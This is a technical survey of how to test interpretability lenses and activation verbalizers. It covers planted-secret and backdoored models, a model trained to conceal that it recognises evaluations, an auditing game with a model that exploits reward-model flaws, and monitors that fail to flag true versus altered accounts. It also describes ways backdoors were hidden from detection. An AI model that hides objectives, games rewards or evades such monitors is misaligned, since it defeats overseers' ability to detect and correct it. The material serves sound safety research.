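These tests run on ordinary models without extra training, so the results apply directly to the model the tester cares about, but less directly to long transcripts. A one-sentence riddle has one hidden concept, and the tester knows roughly where to look for it. In a transcript of 10,000 tokens, the lens has to find the important concept among many others, and often nothing in the text requires the model to represent it at any particular token.

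*The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) recommends WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for lenses that read the "global workspace", meaning the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The guide especially recommends the benchmark's list of what these lenses should be able to do. The guide counts almost anything that turns activations into fairly readable output as a lens, whether the output is a ranked list of tokens or longer text. To compare lenses, a tester therefore needs both a shared set of questions and a rule for deciding when a list and a sentence name the same thing.

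### A small test for "photosynthesis"

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a lens can report "photosynthesis" when the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. An obvious prompt is "The gas that plants give off when they turn sunlight into sugar is", which the model should complete with "oxygen".

To check for a shortcut, the tester deletes the clue and runs the prompt "The gas that plants give off is". The model will very probably still output "oxygen". If so, it can answer the original prompt without using the concept of photosynthesis, and a lens that doesn't show that concept may be correct.

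A better prompt is "The name of the reaction by which leaves make sugar starts with the letter", and the answer is P. The prompt avoids the words "plants" and "process" because the model could copy the P from either one. It also avoids "sunlight", which would help a reader guess the "photo" in "photosynthesis" from the text alone.

Before using the prompt, the tester checks that the model's tokenizer splits "photosynthesis" into more than one token, both with and without a leading space. The tester then runs the prompt without letting the model write out any steps. P has to be the model's top prediction in this wording and in two others, because a single correct letter could be luck.

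The test also needs items in which the concept should be missing or weaker.

| Item | Prompt | Correct answer | Expected readout at "letter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The name of the reaction by which leaves make sugar starts with the letter | P | Photosynthesis |
| Partner | The name of the reaction by which yeast makes alcohol starts with the letter | F | Fermentation, not photosynthesis |
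| Clue removed | The name of the reaction starts with the letter | None | Neither |
| Concept not needed | Leaves make sugar. The name of the month after April starts with the letter | M | May, with photosynthesis weaker than in the target |

The last item tests for text inversion. A reader that recovers the prompt will find leaves and sugar in both versions, so it may report photosynthesis equally strongly in both. Reporting the word is not an error in itself, because the model might well represent photosynthesis while it processes "Leaves make sugar". The test is whether the reports differ between the two prompts at "letter", where only the target requires the name.

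The tester also has to choose the token positions before seeing any readouts. "Sugar" is a good choice because the description is complete there, and "letter" is another because the model has to answer there. The tester has to choose the layers too, using practice items that don't count towards the score. If each word is one token, the target prompt has 14 positions. In a model with 60 layers, that makes 840 places to look, and a tester who searches all of them afterwards will probably find an encouraging readout.

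Copying activations can show whether the hidden state at a chosen position affects the answer. The tester replaces the state at "sugar" in the target prompt with the state at "alcohol" from the partner prompt. If the answer changes from P to F, the state at that position helps determine the letter. The result doesn't depend on any lens, but it can't distinguish a state that represents "photosynthesis" from one that represents only "starts with P".

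That ambiguity matters for a multi-token readout. The model can answer P from the beginning of the name alone. It might have retrieved only "phot", in which case a lens that outputs "photosynthesis" has supplied the ending itself. The tester can add a second pair of prompts that ask for the last letter instead. One describes photosynthesis, where the answer is S, and the other describes photography as the art of taking pictures with a camera, where the answer is Y. The two names probably share their first token in many vocabularies, so that fragment isn't enough to distinguish them. Models tend to do worse on last letters because their input is tokens, not letters, so the tester may have to drop this pair for a small model.

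A few dozen pairs on different subjects would make a usable test, while one concept is only a demonstration. The tester doesn't have to fit the lenses, because *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes matching J-lenses and R-lenses for eight models and the template lens for Qwen3.6-27B.

### Networks built from a known program

In the photosynthesis test, the tester still has to infer what happens inside the model. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, removes that need. It turns a short program into the weights of a transformer (the kind of network language models use) that carries out the program step by step.

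One example program computes, at each position, what fraction of the symbols so far are "x". An MLP block first marks each "x" with 1 and every other symbol with 0. An attention block then averages the marks up to the current position. For the input "x a x x", the marks are 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the fractions are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The compiler gives each variable, such as the mark or the fraction, its own place in the residual stream, so the tester knows exactly what every hidden state contains. The network can't compute the fractions any other way, because its weights implement only this program.

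A good result on a network compiled by Tracr is hard to generalise, because the network keeps concepts separate in the residual stream, while in an ordinary model they overlap. A method that inspected only one number of the hidden state at a time could succeed on the compiled network and fail on any ordinary model.

InterpBench, a 2024 collection by Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, keeps the known programs but trains the weights, so that they look more like those of an ordinary network. Training runs the network on two inputs and copies one part of its activations from one run to the other. If that part is supposed to hold the mark for "x", the network's output should change exactly as the program's output would if someone changed the mark. Training penalises any difference, as well as any change in output after copying a part that the program doesn't use. The resulting answer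 key is nearly exact, though its accuracy depends on how well the training worked.

Neither kind of network can write sentences, which is a serious drawback for testing a multi-token lens. The program above has a variable that means "the fraction of x so far", but the network's vocabulary has no words for it. A J-lens could return only the symbols or numbers that the network outputs. A verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it reads, so a verbalizer for this network would be unable to write a description.

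*MIB*, a broader benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, also doesn't require methods to produce a description in words. It is meant to show whether a new interpretability method is a real improvement, and has two tracks that span four tasks. One track scores methods that find the parts of a network responsible for a task, and the other scores methods that find where a network stores a given variable.

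Compiled networks are still useful for checking a lens builder's tools. If a swap test exchanges two known variables in a Tracr network, the output has to change exactly as the program predicts. If it doesn't, the test code has a bug. On a language model, the same bug could be mistaken for a finding about the model.

### Secret words, user gender and hidden instructions

Researchers make planted-secret models by fine-tuning an ordinary model to learn a secret but not reveal it. These models can use language, but their internal workings are again uncertain. In their main evaluation of Activation Oracles, Karvonen and colleagues used three types of planted-secret model that Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues built in 2025.

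The first type plays Taboo, a word game. Each of 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B-IT gives hints about its own secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without saying it. The word doesn't appear in the training data, so the model must infer it from the hints it learns to give. The second type answers as if the user were a particular gender but denies knowing the user's gender. The third is a version of Llama-3.3-70B that receives an instruction in base64, an encoding that turns text into unreadable strings of characters. It decodes and follows the instruction but doesn't disclose it.

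Karvonen and colleagues asked each model to reveal its secret, recorded its activations, and asked the oracle a single question about them. They wrote two versions of the question for each task and kept the one that did better on a separate set of prompts. The oracle had not been trained on any activations from fine-tuned models.

On Taboo, the oracle named the word 21% of the time. The best earlier method that used the model's internals, which was based on the logit lens, named it 4% of the time. On the hidden instructions, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracle was also much simpler to use, because the earlier methods used up to four steps, tuned by hand for each task.

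The strongest competing method started a new user message with words such as "The secret is" and let the model complete it, without using the activations. The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three tasks. On the third, a tester would have done better without any interpretability method.

Such scores can depend heavily on training settings. On the gender task, an oracle trained only on questions about system prompts scored 91% with the best learning rate (a setting that controls how fast training changes the model) and 65% with the second best. Guessing would score about 50%.

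All the Taboo words that Karvonen and colleagues give as examples are short and common, so each probably takes a single token. The benchmark therefore tests whether a reader can find a hidden concept, but not whether it can name one that takes several tokens. A tester could easily adapt it by training a similar model to give hints about an exact phrase, such as "black hole" or "prompt injection". Since the phrase is never in the prompt, a reader couldn't find it by reconstructing the text, although it could still guess it from hints in the model's replies. On the original benchmark, the oracle did better with a single activation than with those of the whole prompt, which is somewhat encouraging for lenses that read one activation at a time.

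The training fixes what the model was meant to learn, and its behaviour shows that it learned something, but it may have found another way to behave correctly. A Taboo model could learn that "shiny", "metal" and "king" are good hints without representing "gold" at the tokens that the tester reads. PersonaQA, in which a model learns invented biographies, suggests that this worry is realistic. The models correctly answered more than 80% of open questions about the 100 invented people, but their accuracy fell almost to chance when Karvonen and colleagues turned the same facts into yes-or-no questions. In a related dataset, even classifiers trained to find such facts in the activations were right only 25% of the time. The oracles' 14% on the open models should therefore not be compared with 100%, and nobody knows the right ceiling.

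Planted secrets can also be too easy to find. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject may leave traces of that subject in activations on unrelated text, which wouldn't happen with a secret a model had learned another way. The training data for the Taboo and gender models was 90% ordinary chat to reduce this effect.

Karvonen and colleagues' fourth task used those traces deliberately. They fine-tuned two models to give bad advice about money, extreme sports or medicine, and gave the oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's on the same text. An AI agent then used the oracle's answers to describe what had changed. The agent averaged 2 out of 5, the same as with an earlier method that needs about 100 trial runs to tune for each model. A score of 2 means that the agent identified the subject of the bad advice. To score higher, it had to notice that something was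 wrong with the model more generally. But half the training data was ordinary chat, and all but one of the six fine-tuned models behaved well on other subjects, so the higher scores may have depended on finding a problem that most of the models didn't have.

Each of these models differs from its original in one narrow respect. Ordinary post-training changes a model in many ways at once, and Karvonen and colleagues say their results need testing on models trained this way.

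### Backdoors and the value of a twin

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, so an investigator who doesn't know the trigger may never see it. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested whether lenses could reveal the behaviour to someone who has the suspect model and the original, but not the trigger or the training data.

They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to respond to a trigger by giving a fixed reply, working a topic such as whales into its answers, complying with harmful requests, or taking a negative view of one person. The triggers ranged from a rare string of characters to the topic of the prompt. The right answer for each backdoor was a word that names the behaviour, such as "whale", and the score was how high that word ranked in a readout.

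What they read through the lens is the difference that fine-tuning made. One method subtracts the original's weights from the suspect's, layer by layer, and finds the directions in which the changed weights write most strongly into the residual stream:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(original)

The lens then turns each direction into a ranked list of tokens. This requires no prompts because the directions come from the weights. A second method averages the difference between the two models' activations at the first few tokens of unrelated text and applies a lens to the result. A third method lists the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most often, without using a lens.

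The J++ lens, applied to the weight difference, ranked a word for the backdoor in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The settings were five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways, each with and without an attempt to hide it. The J++ lens ranked the word higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings and higher than the J-lens did in 11. The J-lens often improved on the logit lens within single layers, but rarely once the layers were combined, because it also ranked the same unrelated tokens highly in many layers.

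No method was reliable against deliberate attempts to hide the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained versions with a penalty for departing from the original model on prompts without the trigger. This pushed the word far down the rankings of the two methods that rely on ordinary text, but mostly didn't affect the weight difference with the J++ lens. Reordering a network's hidden units along with their connections, which changes the weights but not what the network does, hid the backdoor from the weight-based methods. Training only the layers that read from the residual stream also hid it from them.

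For every backdoor, the team also trained a twin model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Comparison with the twins showed that two apparent successes were false. The first was a set of words about refusing requests, which had looked like signs of one of the harmful-compliance backdoors. The second came from a method that searches for the trigger by finding which tokens the changed weights respond to. It ranked the trigger first or second for some backdoors, but ranked it just as high in the twins. The method had detected a string that appeared often in training, regardless of whether that string activated a backdoor.

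The same precaution would help with any planted secret. If a lens outputs "gold" for a Taboo model, that might only reflect the model's training on a word game about metals. Running the lens on a twin that plays the same game and gives similar hints, but has a different secret word, would show whether the lens had found the secret.

Petrowitsch and colleagues say their score is for comparing methods, not detecting backdoors, since a real investigator doesn't know which word to look for. The score also needs only one revealing token. One token is enough to identify a topic such as whales, but a list of tokens can't express a relation such as hostility to a particular person. The last step of their procedure accepts any lens that can read an arbitrary direction, so template vectors or a MAEM could replace the J++ lens. Because their backdoored models and code are public, this would be a fairly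 easy way to test whether phrases give an investigator more information than tokens do.

### Recognising a test without saying so

A model's belief about whether it is being tested can change from one prompt to the next, unlike a planted secret such as a Taboo word, so a tester needs a separate right answer for each transcript.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an autoencoder's descriptions without a known right answer. They argued that if the descriptions reflect the model's belief that it is being tested, changes that should strengthen or weaken that belief should also change how often the descriptions mention it. They compared test transcripts with real use, rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and steered the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 directly. The descriptions changed as predicted each time, even in transcripts where the model almost never mentioned a test. A second model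 judged which descriptions mentioned the belief, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they labeled by hand.

These comparisons show that the readings contain information about awareness across a set of transcripts, but they can't show whether any single reading is right. For example, the method flagged two of 50 real coding sessions. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the descriptions may have reflected the subject of the conversation rather than a belief about it.

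Donnelly and colleagues built a model to supply the missing labels. They wanted Qwen3.5-27B to put the character § in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, without mentioning this in its written reasoning. First, they trained it on 164,470 invented documents about a company whose "X100" models follow this rule. The trained model used the marker, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was in a test. They then had DeepSeek V4 Pro edit those passages out of the reasoning, and trained Qwen to prefer the edited versions, which kept the marker in the answer.

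The table shows results for five of the 16 sets of prompts. The second and third columns show how often the written reasoning included a remark that the prompt looked like a test question.

| Prompts | Original model's remarks | Trained model's remarks | § when told it is an X100 model | § when also told this is an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 34.5% | 17.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
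| BBH (reasoning problems) | 44.5% | 11.0% | 63.2% | 83.3% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Agentic Misalignment (chances to misbehave) | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| WildChat (real users) | 7.5% | 1.5% | 14.8% | 62.1% |

They then tried to predict the marker from activations recorded before it appeared, using ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring J-lens readouts, and Activation Oracles. They fitted every method on the original Qwen model, so that none could learn what § had come to mean. For the J-lens, they summed the probabilities of words about evaluation and averaged over layers 24 to 58. Some versions subtracted the probabilities of words about real use or of control words. They asked the oracle "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" and reversed the options in case its answer depended on their order.

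The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen transcript with the marker scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. None of the three families of methods consistently beat guessing, although Donnelly and colleagues consider the test easy in several respects. For example, the model relies on conspicuous signs of a test and later reveals its judgement through the marker.

However, the § marker is an imperfect answer key for whether the model knows it is being evaluated. It appears on almost every exam question but almost never on the Agentic Misalignment prompts, even when the system prompt states that the interaction is an evaluation. A model that has just read that statement presumably represents it somewhere, so a missing § on those prompts is poor evidence that the model is unaware. The marker may mean something closer to "this looks like an exam question". If so, a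 lens that correctly reported awareness of the evaluation in those transcripts would be scored as wrong.

The training may also have weakened the directions that the lenses detect. A J-lens finds directions that tend to lead to particular words, and the training taught the model not to write about being tested. The model could have learned this by no longer forming those directions. The methods were also fitted on the original model, and the same concept may have a slightly different direction after fine-tuning. A probe trained on the § labels could help to separate these explanations. If it predicted the marker well from the same activations, the information was there and the other methods failed to detect it.

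This result doesn't contradict the one for Opus 4.6, because Donnelly and colleagues did not test an autoencoder, and predicting a label for each transcript is harder than detecting a shift across many. Their result is more relevant to a monitor, which has to classify individual transcripts.

### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

In all the tests above, someone tells the reader what kind of thing to look for. A real investigator starts with only a model and perhaps a suspicion. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues built a test of this situation, which they called an auditing game. They trained a model to exploit invented flaws in reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning. One invented flaw was that the graders gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated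 the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, and the fourth, which did not, had no access to the model's internals or training data.

The correct answer is the objective the trainers gave the model, and an investigator gets credit for finding this root cause, not just an odd habit such as the chocolate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same model to AI agents, some of which could read its activations through a natural language autoencoder. The agents with the autoencoder found the root cause more effectively than agents with other tools. They could also succeed without seeing the data that had misaligned the model, which agents in earlier work had needed. The autoencoder had not been trained on that data either.

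In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-lens on an easier version of this problem. They found "reward" and "bias" in the readouts of a model trained to exploit reward-model flaws, and "secretly" and "trick" in those of a model inclined to write malicious code. The problem was easier because the readouts came from prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, as Petrowitsch and colleagues note, and finding such prompts is much of an investigator's work.

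An agent can win an auditing game even if the lens is inaccurate. The model's replies contain clues, and the agent may have learned about this particular model from the published research, which is now more than a year old. Agents without the lens have the same advantages, so comparing success rates with and without it is more informative than the success rate alone. Even a real improvement doesn't show that individual descriptions are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading an autoencoder's output for recurring themes because its details are often false, and a recurring theme may be enough for an agent to ask the right next question.

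Of these tests, auditing games are the most similar to how people would use a lens, but each game requires a specially trained model and a long investigation, and gives only one answer. This model also learned its objective partly from documents that described the reward models' flaws in plain English, so it may represent the objective in a form that is easy to put into words. An objective that developed during ordinary training, without anyone describing it, might be much harder to name with the same lens.

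## Checking where a description comes from and whether the model uses it

A description can be true without telling the user anything about the model. Suppose a customer writes to a chatbot: "My third replacement kettle arrived broken and I am furious. Please send the refund to my old card." A tester records the activation at "card", and a verbalizer describes it as "The customer is angry." The verbalizer could have arrived at this sentence in three ways:

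- The target model worked out that the customer is angry and still represents this at "card", perhaps because it affects the tone of the reply.
- The activation contains traces of the earlier words, and the verbalizer recovered "furious" from them. This is text inversion.
- The activation shows only that the text is a complaint, and the verbalizer knows that people who complain are usually angry.

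Only the first gives the user information about the target's processing. The second repeats text the user can already read, and the third would produce the same sentence for a calm complaint. They can also combine. For example, the verbalizer might recover "third replacement" and infer the anger on its own.

### Correct answers without the activation

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether verbalizers provide information beyond what is in the input text. The researchers used Patchscopes and a verbalizer trained on LatentQA to answer questions about six kinds of fact, such as the currency of a country. As a baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the text and the question, but no activation.

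With Llama-3.1-8B, the trained verbalizer averaged 64%, Patchscopes 38% and the text-only baseline 64%. With Ministral-8B, they averaged 61%, 27% and 68%, respectively. Patchscopes scored lowest with both models, even though it produced one output per layer and got credit if any output contained the answer.

The verbalizers were not given the text, so Li and colleagues tested whether it could be recovered from the activations. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from activations, then gave only the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama. The Llama averaged 64%, compared with 61% for the trained verbalizer reading the same layer. Reconstructions from a single activation were much worse but still led to the right answer about 30% of the time, compared with about 10% for Patchscopes at that layer. Reconstructing the text is therefore enough to explain the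 verbalizers' scores, although this doesn't prove that they work that way.

Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of invented biographies later used to test Activation Oracles, to separate the verbalizer's knowledge from the target's. In the first version, people's home countries and tastes fit their names. The second version shuffles these facts among the people, and the third uses made-up countries and foods. The trained verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time in the first version, 3% in the second and never in the third. When the target had learned the shuffled facts, the verbalizer's answers matched the unshuffled facts better than the shuffled ones, so the answers were mostly guesses based on the names.

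They then trained the verbalizer on the made-up facts and had it read activations from a target that had never learned them. It averaged 27% across the six attributes, compared with 24% when the target had learned them too. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing accounts for part of both scores. But a verbalizer that relied on the activations should have done clearly better when the target had learned the facts.

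Newer methods partly address this concern. Activation Oracles, which have much broader training, answered some PersonaQA questions correctly when the text could not have supplied the answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that their autoencoder can't be copying the whole input, because its descriptions are under 500 tokens and the training contexts were longer, though it does sometimes quote sentences word for word. They also think an unprompted description is better evidence than an answer to a question. Asking an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian, for example, already suggests an answer.

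In their auditing game, the descriptions could still reflect the verbalizer's own knowledge. Both halves of the autoencoder began as copies of the misaligned model, which had learned about the reward-model flaws from an invented Oxford study, so when a description named that study, the name could have come from the verbalizer's weights. However, descriptions from autoencoders for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, which suggests that the activation mattered. A verbalizer that was just reciting what it had learned should have mentioned reward models at both layers.

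### Useful descriptions made of unsupported claims

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an autoencoder's output is confabulation. A judge model split each description into claims and compared them with the text that produced the activation. A second judge, which saw only the description, had to identify properties of the text, such as its topic or tense, and pick the true continuation from ten options. The table shows the results for four autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released.

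| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | Properties identified | Continuation identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

One example shows how a description can be both useful and unreliable. The text gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly says that the text reveals someone's real name, but gives the name as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell. This description would help someone choose between ten continuations, even though it would mislead anyone who wanted the name.

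The first column probably overstates how much is false. A claim counts as unsupported if the text neither states nor implies it, which could include a correct report of something the model inferred or expected to come next. A verbalizer that only repeated the input would score perfectly. However, an invented surname is unlikely to be a correct report of what the model inferred or expected.

When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models, the descriptions contained more unsupported claims and writing faults as reconstruction improved. They also became more specific to their own text. The team tested this by pairing similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asking the judge to say who lent the book. Early in training, the judge typically gave the correct answer two to three times as much probability when it read the right text's description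 as when it read the partner's. After a few hundred updates, the ratio was between about 3 and 11.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their own runs. They defend the method by pointing out that claims about a text's theme are right more often than claims about details, and that most false claims are related to the text. For instance, given a passage on Korean history, the autoencoder named a real chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Deleting a true claim from a description also hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the difference was noisy.

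Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer another interpretation of that last result. Deleting a false but related claim also hurt reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one. They conclude that reconstruction rewards text for pointing to the right region of activation space, whether or not the text is true. Their example is a description that links a state to words like "sorry" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the second part earns the same score whether it is right or wrong. The deletion experiment can't settle this because it covered only claims about the text, not about the model's reasoning.

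Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. Suppose activations have length one, and let μ be the average of all the activations that fit a description. The smallest average squared error that any reconstruction u of length one can achieve is

smallest average of ‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2‖μ‖

Now suppose h is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The average is zero, so the error is 2. The description "horizontal" is informative because it rules out up and down, but left and right still average to zero, so the error is still 2.

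Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the description "horizontal" identifies the original as right. Flow-NLA lowered the share of unsupported claims from 78–84% to 61–73% on the three models, while the descriptions stayed about as useful. The new reward still does not check whether claims are true.

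### Can a monitor tell a true account from a near miss?

Someone who monitors a model needs to reject accounts of its behaviour that are close to the truth but false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, October 2026) measures whether descriptions help them do this. It also proves that reconstruction scores can't guarantee that descriptions help, because the scores would stay the same if the verbalizer and reconstructor used a private code.

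The study used 96 real conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts, such as one of what the user had asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account, changing one or two claims in each version. A judge model read the autoencoder's description of one activation near the end of the conversation and picked the account that fitted the description best. The score is the share of false accounts that rank below the true one, with ties counting as half.

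A judge can sometimes spot the true account without any evidence, because the false ones are all edits of it. Denamganaï therefore repeated every test with the description from a different conversation and used that score as a floor:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

With Qwen's descriptions the score was 0.615, which is 0.052 above the floor of 0.563. That gain is about 12% of the 0.437 between the floor and a perfect score of 1. The second column of the table shows an easier test in which the false accounts describe other conversations.

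| Evidence (Qwen2.5-7B) | Score against other conversations | Gain against altered accounts | Gain after rewording the true account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation itself | 0.970 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Autoencoder description | 0.857 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Linear probe on the activation | 0.857 | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The descriptions usually identify the conversation but barely help to separate true claims about it from false ones. The gain was about 25% with Gemma, compared with 19% for an Activation Oracle's output on the same model and at most 7% for a logit lens list on either Gemma or Qwen. A reconstructor from Gemma's autoencoder, which had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer, ranked accounts from Qwen's descriptions about as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did, so private codes shared by a verbalizer and its reconstructor don't explain the low gains.

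The verbalizer may have gained little because a single activation near the end of a conversation does not contain most of the details. The probe also gained little, which supports this explanation. But the probe was general-purpose, and one trained to detect a particular detail might have found it.

A second test removes that doubt because its question is about something the activation does contain. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is D. In some cases, the model switched from B to D when the hint was added. In others, the hint named the answer that the model also gave without it. The two kinds of transcript look the same, and only the run without the hint shows whether the hint changed the answer.

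Linear probes partly distinguished the two cases, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemma. But none of the 1,095 autoencoder descriptions mentioned a hint, and no monitor that read them gained more than 8%.

This study read one description at one position, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur over many tokens. A hint might appear in the description of another token. The Activation Oracle was also at a disadvantage because its only instruction was "Describe this text." Even so, the descriptions omitted information that was in the activation they described.

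Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also advise users to treat descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that this works best where it is least needed, because ordinary behaviour is fairly easy to check independently, while a real hidden objective has no known answer to check against. The hint test avoids this problem by running the model again without the suspected cause, but it is much less clear how to run a model without a suspected intention.

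### When the reader misses a concept

A lens can also fail to mention a concept because of its own training. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained Activation Oracles on activations from Taboo models, each of which hides a secret word. The oracles often became worse at naming their own model's secret in particular, although the researchers had expected them to specialize in it. In the clearest setting, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. Probes could still find the word inside the oracle, so the information had reached the oracle but was missing from its answer.

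The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the secret. Even so, a tester who adapts an oracle to a suspect model should keep the unadapted oracle and compare the two oracles' answers. If an oracle fails to mention a concept, the tester should not treat that as evidence that the concept is absent.

### Four controls, in the order to run them

1. Give a describer only the text. The tester shows a language model at least as capable as the verbalizer the visible text and the same question, with no activation. If it also says that the customer is angry, the item can't show that the lens adds anything. This control rules out credit for what any reader could work out. It comes first because it takes the least effort and identifies items that aren't worth testing further. A tie doesn't make the readout false, since the target may well represent what a reader would infer.

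2. Use activations from a model that lacks the secret. For a Taboo model whose word is "gold", the tester runs the same text through the original model and gives those activations to the same verbalizer. If the verbalizer still says "gold", the word came from the text or from its own knowledge. The autoencoder in the auditing game could face the same test with activations from the original Claude Haiku 3.5. Where there is no planted secret, Li and colleagues suggest inputs to which the target and the verbalizer give different answers. If the target believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the verbalizer reports "Canberra", it isn't reading the target's belief.

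3. Shuffle the activations. The tester keeps the question and the candidate answers but supplies the activation from another text. Any remaining success comes from the wording of the question, common answers or flaws in the candidates. The resulting floor can be far from the 50% that one might assume, and in Denamganaï's main test it ranged from 0.32 to 0.70. The tester then repeats the shuffle with a close partner, such as a calm letter about a broken kettle. This shows whether the readout depends on the customer's mood or only on the subject of the letter.

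4. Look for claims that recur at neighbouring positions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim about the final token was more likely to be true if it had also appeared at earlier ones. Recurrence helps to rule out one-off inventions. It can't rule out text inversion or a stereotype, because neighbouring tokens share a context and the verbalizer brings the same habits to each of them. For that reason it comes last.

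The token at which a claim appears can also be informative. In one of their cases, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and was using that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the conflict at that point and had not been planning to deceive. A separate method, which traces the features that contribute to an output, confirmed that the model had computed its answer before calling the tool.

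### From a sentence to an intervention

A readout can pass all four controls even if the model doesn't use what it describes. Šekrst and Geld's standard for evidence of use is an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. When researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

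The describer has no part in the result of a swap like this, so its own knowledge can't explain a success. The same is true of ablation, but ablation tests only the weaker prediction that "Austin" will become less likely.

Texas has a direction of its own, but a sentence such as "the customer is angry about a third broken kettle" does not. An autoencoder's reconstructor can provide one. The tester takes a description z and changes one claim everywhere it occurs, which gives z′. The reconstructor turns both texts into activations, and the tester subtracts one from the other:

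Δ = ĥ(z′) − ĥ(z)

Most of what the two descriptions share, including their shared confabulations, should roughly cancel. The tester then adds the difference to the target's activation h, with a strength α:

h′ = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description at the line break, and added the resulting vector at that position only. With α at 0.5 or more, "rabbit" no longer appeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

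Other lenses need a different source for the two vectors. The oracle lens can get them from its frozen reconstructor. A MAEM's texts put the target in a similar state, so the tester can edit the text, run both versions through the target and subtract the hidden states. An Activation Oracle has no reconstructor, so the tester would have to write the oracle's answer and the altered answer as two matching sentences, then run both through the target and subtract the hidden states.

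Before intervening, the tester should check that the two vectors differ by more than a paraphrase would cause. The formula scales Δ to a fixed length, however small it is. If the edit barely changes the reconstructor's output, as may happen when the edit changes who does what to whom, the tester adds mostly noise at full strength.

### Interpreting failures and successes

When an intervention has no effect, the readout may still be right. The direction may be inexact. This seemed to be the case for the "what does it mean" directions, because removing them did nothing but pushing against them worked. The layer or position may also be wrong. In the rhyme experiment, replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description did not change what Opus 4.6 wrote, but it worked consistently in Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan.

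The model may also have several copies of the information, so removing one may not change its answer. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". On average, the model's score for the right name was 3.7 higher than for the wrong one. Removing a feature specific to one name reduced this lead by about 0.7, but even with fifteen such features removed, the model preferred the right name in 98% of prompts. The features that distinguished the names most sharply tended to have weaker effects, so a clear readout isn't a sign of strong influence.

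The tester can check whether a failure is informative by running the same procedure at the same layer on a concept already known to affect the answer. If that test also fails, the problem is in the experiment.

A successful intervention can also mislead, because a strong enough push towards a word will produce that word whether or not the model had planned it. Some of the edited couplets ended with phrases like "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", which looks more like the intervention forcing words into the line than the model making a new plan.

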